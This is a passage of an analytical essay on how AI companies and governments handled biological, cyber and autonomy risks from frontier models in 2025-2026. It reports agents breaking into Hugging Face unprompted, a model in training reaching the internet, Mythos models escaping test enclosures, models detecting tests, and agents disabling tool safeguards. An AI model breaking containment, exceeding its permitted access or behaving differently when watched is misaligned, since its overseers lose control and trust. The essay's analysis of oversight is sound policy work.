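Acting early makes sense when the possible harm is large and the safeguards are tolerable. But it also means the dates in the table reflect the companies' uncertainty as well as their models' abilities. If two companies have identical models, the one with worse tests will sooner reach the point where it can't rule out danger. The 2025 announcements are therefore weak evidence that chatbots could help a novice make a weapon by then. The laboratory trial that summer, which used the leading models of the time, found no clear benefit on its main measure.

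OpenAI's cyber announcement of August 2026 began the same way. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that after expert assessments and a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that its model had reached the Critical level, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI made the designation formal.

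The episode also tested the strictest rule in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which was to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. This was narrower than a reader of the framework might have expected, but it was defensible because OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical and was writing the requirements as it went. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but eleven days after the first warning it was still promising to do so.

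### Companies as their own judges

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make decisions about risk also have a product to sell. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the trust that oversees the company only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee provides oversight.

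AI companies can also change the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 had to withstand, about a week before it first applied the standard. On 26 May 2026 it revised the definition of CB-2. Two weeks later, it wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached CB-2. Anthropic said the first change matched the threats it was most worried about and the second described the danger more accurately. Those reasons may be sound, but when a company rewrites a standard shortly before applying it, outsiders have little way to tell whether the change improved the standard or merely suited the company.

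Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 required considerable judgement. The company asked teams of experts to work on two demanding biological design problems with the model. Most of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but he called such decisions "a function of vibes" and wanted to know what result would have changed the answer.

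He disagreed with Anthropic about automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a newer internal model rather than Mythos 5.2, but he considered the two close in ability. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress, and since July it has excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. METR's estimate is close enough to the threshold that the exact definition matters, though it does not prove that Anthropic has crossed it.

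AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that OpenAI's 2025 framework gives no details of the tests behind its thresholds. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which runs those tests, in July, and OpenAI denied it.

Self-reporting has uncovered real failures. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) puts the gap at 11 months. The disclosure reflects well on Anthropic, but it also shows that a company can describe its safeguards in good faith and be wrong about whether they are switched on. Outside testers now examine some models before release,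 but they still can't overrule the company. Britain's AISI and METR were among those who examined the model behind Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Why cyber and autonomy rose in 2026

An AI model that is good at hacking can find a flaw, write software to exploit it and use it on a real system, all through a computer. Investigators can then examine the damage. Someone who gets dangerous biological advice must still obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory before they can cause harm. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* uses this difference to explain why governments reacted to cyber risk first and why they might not recognise the equivalent moment in biology.

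According to SecureBio, Anthropic's Claude Mythos pushed cyber risk to the top of the American AI agenda. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. Anthropic first gave it to selected companies and agencies so they could repair their systems. Two months later it released a version called Fable to the public, and officials worried that users would get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide in response. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

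No biological warning had led to such an abrupt intervention. In 2023, officials responded to Casagrande's test tubes with a reporting rule that took months to draft. SecureBio thought the government had improvised its handling of Fable and wanted independent testing in place before a similar scare over biology. SecureBio tests models and would benefit from such a policy, but the confusion it described is a fair argument for preparing.

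In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so the breach was both a cyber incident and a loss of control. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to escape its restrictions could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But OpenAI had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools.

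Within days of the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored the work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new caution to the breach and the warning about Astra. It reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and a longer delay to the largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

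A second pause followed in September, after a model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access.

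Anthropic, like OpenAI, was affected, and by September it had disclosed four hacking incidents involving its own models. In tests of whether a model would break out of a deliberately weak enclosure, Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The apparent improvement is large, but the newer model also suspected more often that it was being tested, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Evidence about autonomy is thus sometimes as indirect as evidence about biology, but in 2026 autonomy, unlike biology, also had an incident with a named victim.

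Legislators also responded to the incidents. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI systems and wanted the committee to take up the bill in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The revisions Lori Trahan was considering by November also concerned incidents and AI systems that help build their successors. That month House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues describe it as a "rapid-response body" for when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

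OpenAI's public statements also shifted towards dangers in its own research programme. In 2023 the companies' best-known warning to legislators was about an attacker using a chatbot. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that AI systems improving themselves without adequate safeguards could leave people unable to direct the process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI said this was not yet happening and that nobody should attempt it until it was safe.

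### Whether biology lost its place

Governments and companies mostly did no less about biology after the spring of 2026, which suggests that cyber and autonomy had not displaced it. The heads of four AI companies signed the letter on DNA screening in June, after Mythos had drawn attention to cyber. Britain announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October, and the White House issued its DNA policy in November. The deepest American cuts, to the White House biosecurity staff, came in early 2025, well before the cyber scare, so it can't have caused them.

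The US government's oversight of AI models came to emphasize biology less, moving from the CBRN provisions of Biden's order to the cybersecurity provisions of Trump's June 2026 order. American biosecurity policy instead advanced mainly through controls on synthetic DNA. Officials increasingly treated cyber risk as a problem with models and biological risk as a problem with materials, so they addressed the two through somewhat different policies.

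The testing institutes AISI and CAISI both kept chemical and biological weapons in their mandates, but their most prominent results of 2026 were about cyber. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because an institute can publish more about a simulated hacking attempt than about a model's knowledge of virology. A count of published reports would therefore exaggerate any decline in biological testing.

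Companies also kept stricter controls on biology than their public statements might suggest. In August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, because its filters had blocked too much harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that the model still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology. With Fable 5.2 in November, biology blocks fell by about another 40 per cent and cyber blocks by about 60 per cent. Even then, Fable blocked most biology research but only high-risk cyber tasks. Anthropic said its safeguards were as robust as before, so the reductions seem to reflect better targeting more than reduced concern.

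Autonomy now receives more space in Anthropic's risk assessments. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with more than 60 pages on misalignment. Length is a poor measure of priority, though, because a company can freely describe how it monitors its own AI systems but must withhold details about weapons.

Some of the new concerns also involve biology. In July, the Frontier Model Forum listed loss of control among the biological risks of AI agents, since an agent that runs several biological tools with little supervision may be hard to interrupt. It cited experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore or disable those tools' safeguards. The same month, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs made better tests of such agents a near-term biosecurity priority. A framework that treats weapons and autonomy separately could miss a danger that belongs under both.

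### The worst case and the first to arrive

People who want biology to remain the priority point to the scale of the possible harm. OpenAI estimates in its framework that a new agent of the most dangerous kind could kill millions of people, with few defences available. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. Mozilla used successive Claude models to find weaknesses in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers said each round had left fewer and subtler ones. By contrast, nobody can distribute immunity to a new virus within days. SecureBio adds that pathogens reproduce themselves and that attackers have the advantage over defenders.

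SecureBio's index of models' biological abilities, which combines several computer tests into one score, has also risen steadily across generations. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because they refuse more questions. Like the tests it combines, the index provides little evidence about success in a laboratory.

The misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are more direct evidence because they involved real users, not volunteers in a trial. Scientists used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that some were in state-backed research groups. That headline overstates the evidence, because research that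 could support a weapon may have a medical purpose.

Some evidence on autonomy supports the opposing argument, that biology took attention from dangers that arrived sooner. OpenAI had safeguards for a model rated High in biology a year before it monitored all training in which its most capable models used tools. In 2024, Anthropic decided that self-copying AI did not need its stronger safeguards, but kept them for CBRN weapons. The companies might have prevented some of the 2026 breaches if they had put as much effort into containing their own agents.

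The argument is much weaker for cyber. OpenAI tracked cyberattacks from its first framework, Biden's order named them alongside CBRN weapons, and AISI had made them one of its two misuse subjects by early 2024. Officials had been warned and had paid for tests, but they had no plan for a model that did well on them. There is also no direct evidence that work on biology caused the gaps in containment. Monitoring was expensive and slowed research, which would have discouraged it even without any concern about biological risks.
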